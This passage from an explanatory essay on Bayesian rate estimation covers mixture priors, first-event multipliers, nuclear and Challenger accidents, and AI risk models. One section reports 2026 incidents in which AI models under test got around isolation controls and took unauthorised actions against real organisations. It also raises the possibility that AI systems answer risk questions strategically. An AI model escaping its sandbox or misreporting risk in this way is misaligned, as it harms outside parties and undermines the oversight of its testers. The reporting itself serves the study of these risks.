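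The objection about using the data twice applies to these methods too. *From priors to performance* (2026) classifies the self-adapting mixture as empirical Bayes rather than fully Bayesian. Empirical Bayes methods estimate part of the prior from the current data. Egidi and colleagues defend such priors as approximations to a larger model in which the weight is unknown. They also describe a correction by Darnieder, which removes from the likelihood any information the analyst has already used to set the prior. If that information was a sufficient statistic, the data-dependent prior is already the posterior. For Poisson data with a known exposure, the total count is sufficient, so an analyst who used it to set the weight would have nothing left to update with. A weight fixed in advance avoids the problem because the ordinary update adapts it to the data.

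### When the experts disagree

Linear pooling, the usual way to combine several experts' distributions, also produces a mixture, because it takes a weighted average of their densities. The pooled variance includes the spread between the experts' means as well as each expert's own uncertainty. Penn pools the distributions of two experts whose means for a response rate are 0.30 and 0.42, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.10. The pool has a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.109, which is larger than either expert's.

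The alternative, logarithmic pooling, takes a geometric average of the densities. For rare events, the two methods can give very different results. Suppose a second expert has five pseudo-events in only 500 pseudo-years, giving a mean of 1 in 100, and the analyst weights both experts equally.

| Pooling method | Mean before the data (per 10,000 years) | After no accident in ten years | After one accident |
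|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50 | 47 | 116 |
| Logarithmic | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

In the linear pool, one accident raises the second expert's weight from 50% to 99%. The logarithmic pool is a single gamma distribution with five pseudo-events in 25,250 pseudo-years, so it has no weights to update, and an accident that supports the second expert's view can't restore its influence.

Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, combine eight illustrative estimates of how well security controls stop attacks in a linear pool, because it preserves the experts' disagreement. But their model then reduces the pool to one conservative figure, which discards that disagreement. They also weight experts by self-rated expertise and concede that arithmetic on such ratings is not strictly valid. Penn warns that when experts' distributions barely overlap, pooling can hide a disagreement that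 should be reported separately.

A pooled prior covers only the opinions in the pool. If all the experts rely on the same mistaken engineering argument, none of their distributions will allow for the true rate, so the analyst still needs to include a vague component in the prior.

### Does the mixture remove prior dominance?

The vague part of the prior allows only partly for the experts being wrong, even if an accident occurs. About two-thirds of the resulting estimate of 0.020 per year comes from the observed rate, and nearly all the rest comes from the vague part's prior mean. The vague part is worth 50 pseudo-years, so it still outweighs a ten-year record by five to one. After five accidents in ten years, the estimate would be 0.09 per year, although the observed rate would be 0.5.

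If no accident occurs, the estimate depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions rather than the experts'. The mixture gives a 99.5% chance of a decade without an accident, which would lower the estimate from 6.0 to 4.8 in 10,000. About 80% of that lower estimate comes from the vague part of the mixture, which would have a weight of 4.6% and a mean of 83 in 10,000. A decade without an accident does little to test either number.

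The analyst has multiplied the experts' figure by six before seeing any data. The higher figure is the correct average, and the experts' own was too low, if there really is a one-in-20 chance that their argument fails and the rate would then be around 1 in 100. The experts could reasonably object to the increase if the analyst has no grounds for the 1 in 100.

The mixture at least makes the estimate easier to correct with data. After 100 years without an accident, the estimate falls by two-thirds, to 2 in 10,000, whereas under the experts' prior alone it would fall by 0.2%. Those 100 years make the high rates in the vague part of the mixture less plausible, because that part has a pseudo-exposure of 50 years, compared with 50,000 for the experts' prior.

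An analyst should therefore publish the separate estimates and their probabilities as well as the average. After the quiet decade, the rate is about 1 in 10,000 if the experts' argument holds and 83 in 10,000 if it fails, with a 4.6% chance that it fails. A reader who would have started with a 1% chance that the argument fails can then calculate an estimate of 1.8 in 10,000.

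## How far should an estimate move after the first event of its kind?

One severe accident in ten years would triple the experts' estimate under their gamma prior. Under a lognormal prior with the same 90% range, it would raise the estimate nearly fortyfold. The difference comes from the priors' coefficients of variation (CV, the standard deviation divided by the mean).

### The first-event multiplier

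If the rate is λ, the probability of exactly one event in an exposure t is λt e^(−λt). When the exposure is so short that λt is small for every rate that matters, the exponential is close to one and the likelihood is proportional to λ. Updating then multiplies the weight of each possible rate by the rate itself, so the new mean is the prior average of λ² divided by the prior average of λ. The average of λ² is the squared mean plus the variance, which gives:

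posterior mean = prior mean × (1 + CV²)

The multiplier is 1 + 1/a for a gamma prior with shape a, and exp(σ²) for a lognormal prior, where σ is the standard deviation of the log of the rate.

| Prior | First event multiplies the mean by |
|---|---|
| Gamma, shape 5 | 1.2 |
| Gamma, shape 1 | 2 |
| Gamma, shape 0.5 | 3 |
| Lognormal, error factor 3 | 1.6 |
| Lognormal, error factor 10 | 7 |
| Lognormal, error factor 30 | 72 |
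| Lognormal, error factor 100 | 2,500 |

The prior mean does not affect the multiplier. An expert who says 1 in 1,000 and one who says 1 in a million will both triple their estimates if both use a gamma prior with a shape of 0.5. By stating a spread, the experts have already settled how far one event should move them. If they want to move tenfold after an accident, their lognormal prior should have had an error factor of about 12. (A mixture prior follows the same rule, with the vague component adding most of the variance.)

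The largest multipliers in the table almost never apply in practice. The earlier lognormal, with a median of 1 in 10,000 per year and an error factor of 100, has a multiplier of 2,500. That figure depends on rates of hundreds of accidents a year or more, so it would hold only if the accident came within minutes of the start of observation. If the accident comes within ten years instead, the mean rises from about 0.005 to 0.037 per year, a factor of seven.

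Earlier years without an event also affect how far the first event moves the estimate, but only for some priors. They leave a gamma prior's shape parameter, a, unchanged, so the first event always multiplies the estimate by 1 + 1/a. They thin a lognormal prior's upper tail, which reduces its multiplier. The two priors for small pipe breaks started with the same mean and variance, and therefore the same multiplier of 7.1. After 2,102 reactor-years without a break, the gamma's multiplier is still 7.1, but the lognormal's has fallen to 1.8. A break at that point would raise the gamma estimate from 76 to about 540 per million reactor-years and the lognormal estimate from 350 to about 650, closing most of the gap that had opened between them.

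### Core melts around the time of Three Mile Island

In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) estimated the core-melt rate of US reactors. The paper appeared in May 1979, two months after the Three Mile Island accident, but did not include it. They first built a distribution from operating experience, including near misses, and then updated it with the WASH-1400 estimate. They treated that estimate as one expert's opinion and allowed for the possibility that its critics were right.

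The experience consisted of 310 reactor-years without a core melt, but it included a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which they counted as 0.03 of a melt. They judged that WASH-1400's most likely value was probably ten times too low.

Two statisticians objected to Apostolakis and Mosleh's analysis. Martz (1979), in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method*, argued that opinion belongs in the prior and operating data in the likelihood, and that they had reversed the two. Easterling (1980), in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, pointed out that their first distribution put so much weight near zero that it cancelled 0.88 of a core melt when combined with the rest. As a result, only 310 reactor-years had lowered the most probable rate from 15 in 100,000 to 1.8 in 100,000, close to the WASH-1400 figure they had set out to correct.

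All these distributions are gamma, so the multiplier shows how much each would have changed after a first melt. The last two columns are calculated from the published parameters and ignore the small added exposure.

| Distribution | Shape | Exposure (reactor-years) | Mean (per 10,000 reactor-years) | Mean after one melt | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apostolakis and Mosleh, experience only | 0.12 | 120 | 10 | 93 | 9.3 |
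| Apostolakis and Mosleh, final | 1.12 | 6,787 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Martz, WASH-1400 taken at face value | 1.125 | 9,177 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Easterling and Martz, corrected for critics | 2.03 | 6,977 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.5 |

Adding expert opinion reduced the increase in the estimate after a first melt from ninefold to less than twofold. A melt would also have brought the final estimates closer together, because the lowest would have risen the most.

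In *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method"* (1980), Apostolakis and Mosleh conceded that their prior gave too much weight to very low rates. They noted that the correction raised the 95th percentile only from 5 to 6.8 in 10,000, and they thought this percentile mattered more for risk analysis than the most probable value.

The size of the update for Three Mile Island depends on how an analyst counts the partial melt. Counting it as one full core melt nearly doubles Apostolakis and Mosleh's final estimate, while counting it as 0.03 of a melt, the value used for Browns Ferry, raises the estimate by 3%.

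Apostolakis and Mosleh rejected both options in *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method"* (1979). They wrote that it would be inappropriate to treat the accident as "just another statistical point" and that analysts should instead ask experts for their new beliefs. They had good reason, because an accident reveals causes as well as adding to a count, and a cause may be present at every other plant or at none. But the revision then has no limit set in advance, and frightened experts may overreact. Analysts can reduce this problem by publishing the multiplier implied by the old prior next to the experts' new figure and asking the experts to explain the gap. They should not also add the accident to the count, because that would use it twice.

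The same reply shows that even the count can be a matter of judgment. The NRC and EPRI had both examined how often reactors failed to shut down on demand. The NRC counted one failure in 7,908 trials, while one of EPRI's readings of the same experience counted none in 114,332 tests. With a Jeffreys prior, the NRC's count gives a failure probability of about 1.9 in 10,000 and EPRI's gives about 4 in a million.

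### Challenger

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is harder to treat as an update, because NASA had not stated a spread. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), NASA generally preferred qualitative methods, such as lists of critical parts, to failure probabilities.

The accident began with a gas leak through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. A member of the presidential commission that investigated it thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable estimate of the failure rate for mature solid rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials argued that the true rate was much lower because the shuttle carried people and its parts were made to a higher standard.

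Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. Each flight used two boosters, so the record was one failure in 50 booster firings. Suppose an analyst had used the record of other rockets to set a prior of one pseudo-failure in 50 pseudo-firings. After 24 successful flights, the estimate would have fallen to about 1 in 98. The accident would have roughly doubled it, returning it to the original 1 in 50.

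An analyst who had instead accepted 1 in 10,000, expressed as Beta(0.5, 4999.5), would have ended at 3 in 10,000. That estimate would have moved proportionally more than the first analyst's, but it would still be nearly 70 times lower.

Both calculations treat all launches alike. But Challenger took off at 31°F, colder than any earlier shuttle launch, and data from 23 of those launches are strong evidence that the rubber seals in the booster joints were damaged more at low temperatures. The 24 warmer flights therefore provided little evidence about whether a booster would survive a cold launch. The seal damage, which had not yet caused a loss, was better evidence than the count of lost shuttles.

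NASA then spent more than two years redesigning the boosters, so neither 1 in 50 nor 3 in 10,000 applied to the rocket that would fly next.

### One accident at Fukushima, four revisions

In March 2011, three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan after an earthquake and tsunami. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) compared the estimated accident rates for 2010 and 2011 under four models. They used a list of core melts since the 1950s, which had nine entries before Fukushima, and counted Fukushima as one accident.

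| Model | 2010 rate (per 10,000 reactor-years) | 2011 rate | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, no prior | 6.2 | 6.7 | 1.08 |
| Constant rate, gamma prior | 4.1 | 4.4 | 1.08 |
| Rate with a steady time trend | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Rate that drifts, with old data discounted | 0.44 | 19.5 | 44 |

(Their abstract reports a tenfold increase from the last model, which does not match their own estimates.)

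The gamma prior had one pseudo-event in 10,000 reactor-years, based on an NRC assessment of five plants. By 2010, nine observed core melts had raised the shape parameter to ten, so one more event would multiply the estimated rate by 1 + 1/10, or 1.1. An added year of exposure reduced that multiplier to 1.08. Fukushima hardly changed the estimates from the constant-rate models because it was the tenth event of its kind in those models.

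The drifting model uses the same ten accidents but gives older ones less weight. Each year it multiplies the stored evidence by 0.81 before adding the new data. After more than two decades without a melt, the nine earlier accidents together counted as about 0.02 of an event. Fukushima was therefore almost like a first event under a gamma prior with a shape of 0.02, which has a multiplier of about 50.

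Escobar Rangel and Lévêque defend the large revision. They argue that the fleet in 2011 had little in common with the fleet of the 1960s, when several of the core melts occurred, and that Fukushima exposed weaknesses other plants may share, such as underestimated natural hazards and regulators too close to the industry. Their statistical test rejected the assumption that the accidents in different years were independent.

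The case against the 44-fold figure is stronger. The discount makes the model rely mostly on the last five years or so of data. Reactors run for decades, so plants that were still operating supplied much of the evidence it discarded. The resulting rate also implies about 0.85 core melts a year for a world fleet of 433 reactors, but none occurred in the following decade. The trend model's 3.3-fold figure is easier to defend as an allowance for safety improvements, though it assumes that safety improved smoothly.

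### What counts as the same kind of event?

An accident can be the first of its kind or the tenth, depending on how the kind is defined. The next table shows how much Fukushima raises the estimate for each class of accident. Each class starts with the half-event of a Jeffreys prior, and the increases don't include a small reduction for added exposure. Level 7 is the top of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES).

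| Event class | Earlier events | Fukushima multiplies the rate by |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt, Fukushima counted once | 9 | 1.1 |
| Core melt, each reactor counted separately | 9 | 1.3 |
| Level 7 accident | 1 (Chernobyl) | 1.7 |
| Core melt caused by a tsunami | 0 | 3 |

The first event changes the estimated rate less when it is counted in a broader class of events, but the rate for that class may not be the one a regulator cares about. In a narrow class, the revision is large and the rate is poorly known. Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, reconstructed the accident record from published literature because no authoritative public record existed. For five years picked at random from that history, they found a 14% chance of at least one level 7 accident somewhere in the world and a 67% chance of at least one accident at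 level 4 or above. If accidents occur at a constant rate, that is about one level 7 accident every 33 years and one at level 4 or above every four or five years. They attribute much of the uncertainty to the fuzzy definition of an accident.

Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately is doubtful, because one wave disabled them all. Rose and Sweeting, in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, list among the problems of this kind of analysis whether accidents at a single site are independent and whether the known accidents are a random sample of all accidents.

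The way accidents are counted also affects forecasts. Two months after the Fukushima accident, a French newspaper article divided four reactor explosions (three at Fukushima and one at Chernobyl) by 14,000 reactor-years. It concluded that an accident in Europe within 30 years was certain, with a "probability" above 100%. That figure was the expected number of accidents, about 1.2. The chance of at least one accident is 71%, or 46% if Fukushima counts as one event instead of three.

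Assessors who start from engineering models instead of past accidents estimate much lower accident rates. Bizet and Lévêque (2016) contrast a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year from past events with 1 in a million from safety assessments. For 400 reactors, the first rate implies a major accident every 25 years on average, and the second implies one every 2,500 years.

### When the event starts the count

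Many of these studies were done because an accident happened, which makes rates estimated from simple counts too high. If an analyst counts time from a fixed date and publishes when the first event occurs at time T, the natural estimate is 1/T. Half the time, this will exceed the true rate by 44% or more. If the analyst instead stops at the nth event, at time T, the unbiased estimate is (n − 1)/T. This would lower the estimate for the ten core melts by a tenth, but it gives zero for a single event, so it can't be used after the first one.

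This does not affect a Bayesian update, because the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule. But the prior, the event class and the starting date must be chosen without regard to the accident. Suppose 100 similar plants run for ten years and one has an accident. An analyst who looks only at that plant has ten years of exposure, and one who looks at the whole fleet has 1,000. With a Jeffreys prior, their estimates are 0.15 and 0.0015 per year. With the experts' severe-accident prior, they are 3.0 and 2.5 in 10,000. A strong prior partly protects against a badly chosen exposure, but only because it gives little weight to any record.

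If a system is repaired after an accident, the updated rate describes the system as it was before the repairs. An analyst can treat the repaired system as a new one and centre a wider prior on the old estimate. The analyst needs a reason for widening the prior, because its width also determines how far the next accident moves the estimate.

### AI systems that entered real systems during tests

In 2026 several AI developers reported that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet in July and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21. Anthropic and Meta reported intrusions by their own models over the following weeks,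 according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic began counting incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access and found three incidents involving six runs. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

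The first search had missed some runs, and a later one found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic (2026) then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to security, and found no others as severe. The total was four incidents in seven runs. Before July, an outside analyst would have recorded no events for these models, but only because nobody had searched for any.

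The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a separate case in its *Incident Report* (2026), which covers 122 runs of seven models on one security exercise in July. Across ten runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI found no resulting harm.

These reports support very different rates.

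| What is counted | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 runs, all four Anthropic incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| 3 incidents, Anthropic's first review | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| 6 runs, Anthropic's first review | 141,006 runs | 1 in 24,000 |
| 1 incident at AISI | 122 runs | 1 in 122 |
| 10 runs at AISI | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
| 9 Mythos 5 runs at AISI | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |

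The highest rate is about 14 million times the lowest. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave a model no opportunity to enter an outside system, so they are not a useful measure of exposure. The 141,006 runs are a better measure, but they include some that may not have had access.

The AISI runs are a third kind of exposure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's own models reached the internet through a configuration mistake, while AISI had deliberately given them access. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, as evaluators commonly do, and some of its tasks appeared to have no permitted solution when they did have one.

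The numerators are just as debatable. AISI says its 19 actions were not separate incidents, and the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue, lists them as one incident. Some of the agents found and used what earlier agents had left behind, so the ten runs were not independent. Four of Anthropic's seven runs involved attacks on the same company, which had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

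### Was there a prior to update?

None of these reports cites a rate estimated beforehand. AISI writes that the severity exceeded what it had anticipated, and Anthropic writes that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. Without a stated prior mean and spread, nobody can calculate a multiplier or tell whether the developers have revised their views too much or too little.

An analyst could have built a prior from earlier warnings. On July 21, days before the AISI incident, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its tests of security skills. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen a model gain forbidden internet access. Like the Browns Ferry fire, these were near misses, and the analyst would have had to decide what fraction of an intrusion to count each as.

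Even a published prior would have been hard to use without a definition of the event. Suppose an evaluator had put the chance of an intrusion at 1 in 10,000 runs, with a prior equivalent to half a pseudo-event in 5,000 pseudo-runs. Counting the ten AISI runs as separate events would raise that estimate twentyfold, while counting them as one incident would triple it. Anthropic's first review found three intrusions in 141,006 runs, which would lower the original estimate by three-quarters because the evaluator would have expected 14.

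The rate is more useful when split in two, as in a fault tree: the chance that a model under test can reach outside systems, and the chance that it acts against them if it can. Repairs have mostly changed the first of these. AISI (2026) has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring of tests, and open internet access is no longer its standard practice, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Earlier runs therefore provide little evidence about how often models will be able to reach outside systems in future.

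The 2026 incidents are better evidence about the second probability, though mainly for the same model. In a simulated version of one incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the underlying problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5, but they saw similar results in models from other developers. This supports using the 2026 incidents as the starting point for a wide prior on new models. An analyst who carried over nine runs in 43 unchanged would have far too confident a prior. It would contain nine pseudo-events, so the next intrusion would raise the estimate by only about a tenth of its value.

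## How much of published AI risk estimates rests on data?

Researchers have published estimates for several other AI risks, and a reader can examine each input separately. An input can be an observed count, a historical proxy (a record of something similar), a test result, an expert's judgment or, in recent work, a language model's judgment. Only the counts and, less directly, the proxies show how often harm has happened.

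The most detailed estimates come from the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to state hackers stealing weapons designs. Each model estimates the expected damage per year as a product of four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

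The probability of success is itself the product of one probability for each step of the attack. SaferAI estimates every factor without AI (the baseline), with the best AI of late 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that can reliably solve every task in two cybersecurity tests.

### Where the baseline comes from

The baseline draws on police announcements, government agencies, security companies and news reports, most of them from before criminals widely used AI. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. SaferAI publishes its full working for ransomware gangs of about ten people that break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in public-facing software, then steal and encrypt their data. It estimates there are 10 such gangs, with a 90% range of 1 to 40.

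The calculation starts from affiliates, the gangs or individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a criminal service.

| Input | Value | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of one service, LockBit | 193 | observed count |
| Affiliates of eight leading services | 700 | judgment, guided by the LockBit count |
| Share that are gangs of about ten people | about a third | judgment |
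| Share that attack companies of this size | 40% | historical proxy (victims by company size) |
| Share that both steal and encrypt data | 40% | historical proxy (one of several conflicting sources) |
| Share that enter through software flaws | 29% | historical proxy (a survey of victims) |

Only the first input is a count of attackers, and it covers one service. The result also depends on which source is used. SaferAI used one in which about 41% of attacks involved a second form of extortion, but in other sources 83% to 96% of ransomware cases involved data theft. A share of 93% would give about 22 gangs instead of ten.

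SaferAI treats the total of 700 affiliates as certain, and the width of its 90% range comes from three of the shares. Nearly half of that width, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the share of affiliates that are ten-person gangs, which SaferAI varies from 10% to 50% without citing a figure for it.

Attempts per gang are harder to count because attackers and victims seldom publicise failed attacks. Murray and colleagues estimated the number in three ways. Guessing the working time per attack gave 150 attempts a year. Dividing past successes per person by an assumed 10% success rate, then multiplying by ten people, gave 350. Assuming that a gang needs one ransom payment a month to stay motivated gave 400. They settled on 200, with a 90% range from 75 to 500.

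The figure of 350 depends on a doubtful reading of LockBit's record. LockBit had more than 2,500 victims in four years and about 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. SaferAI treats three to four successes a year as the rate for one person, although elsewhere in the same model it counts many affiliates as ten-person gangs. It also estimates that the 700 affiliates comprise about 3,000 people. If successes are proportional to the number of people, LockBit's record implies about 77 attempts a year per gang, close to the bottom of the published range.

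SaferAI has evidence for a higher figure. Two convicted LockBit affiliates each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years. But convicted affiliates may be more active than most.

The success probabilities for individual steps have even less support. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the method, includes three of the twelve probabilities for one scenario, each with a warning that the source material is weak. The best estimate of the probability of successfully running malicious code on the victim's systems is 50%, with a 90% range from 20% to 90%.

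### How strong are these priors?

Neither paper reports an effective sample size, but the published ranges are enough to calculate one. If the probability of running malicious code has a beta distribution, its 90% range is equivalent to observing between four and five attempts. If the number of attempts per gang has a gamma distribution, its range is equivalent to observing about 3.4 events in five days.

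These two priors are therefore very weak, unlike the severe-accident prior with its 5,000 pseudo-years. Reliable records of a few dozen typical attacks would outweigh either one. The estimates stay close to the modellers' judgment because the modellers have no such records, so the remedy is to collect data rather than redesign the priors.

SaferAI's choice of distribution would limit how far its estimates could move if data did arrive. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it uses a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution rescaled to lie between a lowest and a highest possible value. Murray and colleagues consider these limits an advantage because they exclude unrealistic values. But if a prior gives no probability to values above its upper limit, the posterior can't either, however many attacks analysts observe. SaferAI combines its experts' distributions in an equally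 weighted mixture, so the highest limit set by any expert would cap the combined estimate.

### A test score selects an estimate

SaferAI measures AI capability with two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench uses hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws. To estimate each factor at a given level of capability, the modellers asked experts what value it would take if a particular task were the hardest that attackers' AI could reliably solve.

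The models are Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that can be updated with evidence. The only evidence the modellers enter is the benchmark score, which determines which of the experts' answers the model uses. A higher score selects their answers for a harder task. It provides no evidence that those answers are right, because it contains no information about attacks. Updating the answers would require a likelihood based on recorded attacks.

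Choosing the row also takes judgment. In the results that SaferAI used, OpenAI's o3 found the flaws in five BountyBench tasks, which rank 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Language models ranked the tasks, and a human expert checked part of the ranking. The modellers added the five ranks to get 113, then added ranks from 1 upward, stopping before the total exceeded 113. They stopped at task 14, so they treated o3 as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. It had solved two of those 14 and three harder ones.

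The human experts had not considered task 14, so SaferAI used their answers for a different task. Murray and colleagues give that task's rank as 13 in one place and 16 in another. If 16 is correct, their rule should have selected the answers for task 3, which is much easier.

### Nine experts for one model, a language model for eight

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only the ransomware model for small and medium-sized companies. That model has ten factors, and the experts considered five tasks from each benchmark, so each expert supplied 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them.

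For the other eight of the nine models, the estimated effect of AI is the judgment of a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the roles of five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert reviewed the results for implausible values.

SaferAI ran the ransomware model with both human and simulated experts. For probabilities, the simulated experts' answers were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Replacing one group of experts with another tests sensitivity to the prior, and here the total depends heavily on which group SaferAI used.

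The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the five roles may have been too similar, in which case the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, although they had been told that it could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

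In two of the nine models, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI of late 2025 appears to reduce expected damage. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools could slow attackers down or mislead them. But they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowers a mean even when the best guess stays the same. The mean of a PERT distribution is:

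mean = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

With a best guess of 10 and limits of 1 and 40, the mean is 13.5. Narrowing the limits to 5 and 15 lowers the mean by 26%, to 10, even though the best guess stays the same. An analyst should therefore give both estimates ranges of similar width before concluding that AI makes these attackers less effective.

### Which factors are most uncertain?

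The nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit.

Murray and colleagues also measured how much the distribution of total damage would change if one factor's value were known. All four factors contributed similar amounts, so learning the exact number of attackers would still leave most of the uncertainty.

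The experts' stated ranges are an unreliable guide to where they might be wrong. Experts who judged their own uncertainty well should have given wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the experts, with a mean of 0.38.

The models probably underestimate extreme losses too. SaferAI asked experts for the average damage per attack and the uncertainty in that average. A few catastrophic attacks could account for much of the true average, and experts find it hard to factor in such attacks by intuition. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these attacks separately.

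### Epidemics and larger panels

Estimates of biological risk rest even more on judgment. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities.

One of those capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts expected this only after 2030, but testing in 2025 found that an OpenAI model had already done it. This result is evidence against the experts' forecast of AI progress. Like a benchmark score in SaferAI's models, it determines which risk estimate applies, here 1.5%, but doesn't show whether that estimate is accurate.

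Testing that estimate against epidemics would take centuries. The probability of ten years without one is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without an epidemic favours the lower figure by only 1.13 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 250 such years. The absence of attacks sets an upper bound, as Murray and colleagues note, but after ten years without one the 95% limit is still about 26% a year.

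The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of major AI risks and a 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts also collect expert judgments. (In a Delphi study, experts revise their answers after learning what the others think.) A larger panel measures what experts believe more precisely, but it adds no observed events. It also adds less information than the same number of independent judgments would, because experts read the same papers and may share the same mistakes.

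If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth this many independent ones:

independent experts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2 between experts, nine experts provide as much information as 3.5 independent ones, 46 as much as 4.6, and 272 as much as 4.9. The limit is five, however large the panel. The correlation is hard to measure for events that have never happened, and an analyst who treats 272 answers as 272 independent observations may greatly overstate the strength of the resulting prior.

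### Has anyone updated an estimate with outcomes?

SaferAI's published method has no step for revising its estimates with later attack records or for checking whether the two conflict. The modellers considered using AI incident reports as inputs, but in 2025 they judged the reports too scarce and too quickly outdated. The test incidents of 2026 would not supply the missing data, because they involved models acting against their users' intentions rather than criminals using AI as a tool.

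Some of SaferAI's predictions could be tested soon. One of its ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect security companies to be able to detect a rise that large. They also plan to publish predictions before trials that compare people's performance with and without AI. They write that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none occurred, that would be significant evidence against the model.

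The result would still be open to interpretation, because AI capability and the number of attacks are changing at the same time, and SaferAI's models assume that defences stay the same. If damage did not rise, the experts might have overestimated how much AI helps attackers, or defenders might have improved.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts that discussed such problems. (Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI.) They divide the available evidence into experiments, historical records and expert judgment, and find no settled way to combine them:

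- Benchmarks can show that a capability exists, but not how often people will use it or how much harm will follow.
- Incident records suffer from selective reporting, and their damage estimates vary so widely between sources that testing a model against past events is difficult. They also seldom show whether AI contributed to an attack.
- Experts need data to calibrate their judgment, so they cannot fully replace missing records.

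The no-AI baseline will also become harder to estimate as criminals adopt AI in ways outsiders cannot see. An analyst who uses recent attack data as a baseline may count part of AI's effect as existing risk and so underestimate how much AI increases the risk.

The workshop paper rightly urges caution about simulated experts because an AI system would be estimating the danger of systems like itself. Its answers reflect its training data, and more capable systems might recognise the purpose of the questions and answer strategically. Because few human experts know both AI and the relevant field, Jackson and colleagues do not reject the method, but they want it validated and combined with human oversight.

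They see no way yet to validate a whole model of catastrophic risk, since the events it describes have not happened. They suggest testing parts of it, for example by comparing one step's estimated probability with the results of a controlled trial. They also suggest checking whether the ranking of the most important factors stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. A ranking that changes suggests the model is fragile, but a stable ranking is weak evidence of accuracy because the experts may all be wrong in the same way.

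The same limitation applies to their proposal to build several models and compare the results. They argue that confidence should increase when models based on different assumptions agree. That is true if the models use different evidence, but two models that rely on the same experts could agree and both be wrong.

To support updating, Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each input, the evidence for them, and the level of confidence. Such a record would help an analyst decide whether new evidence should change a factor's value or only select a different existing estimate. Workshop participants generally agreed that estimates should be revised when new evidence appears, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule.

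### Is it better to ask experts for the total?

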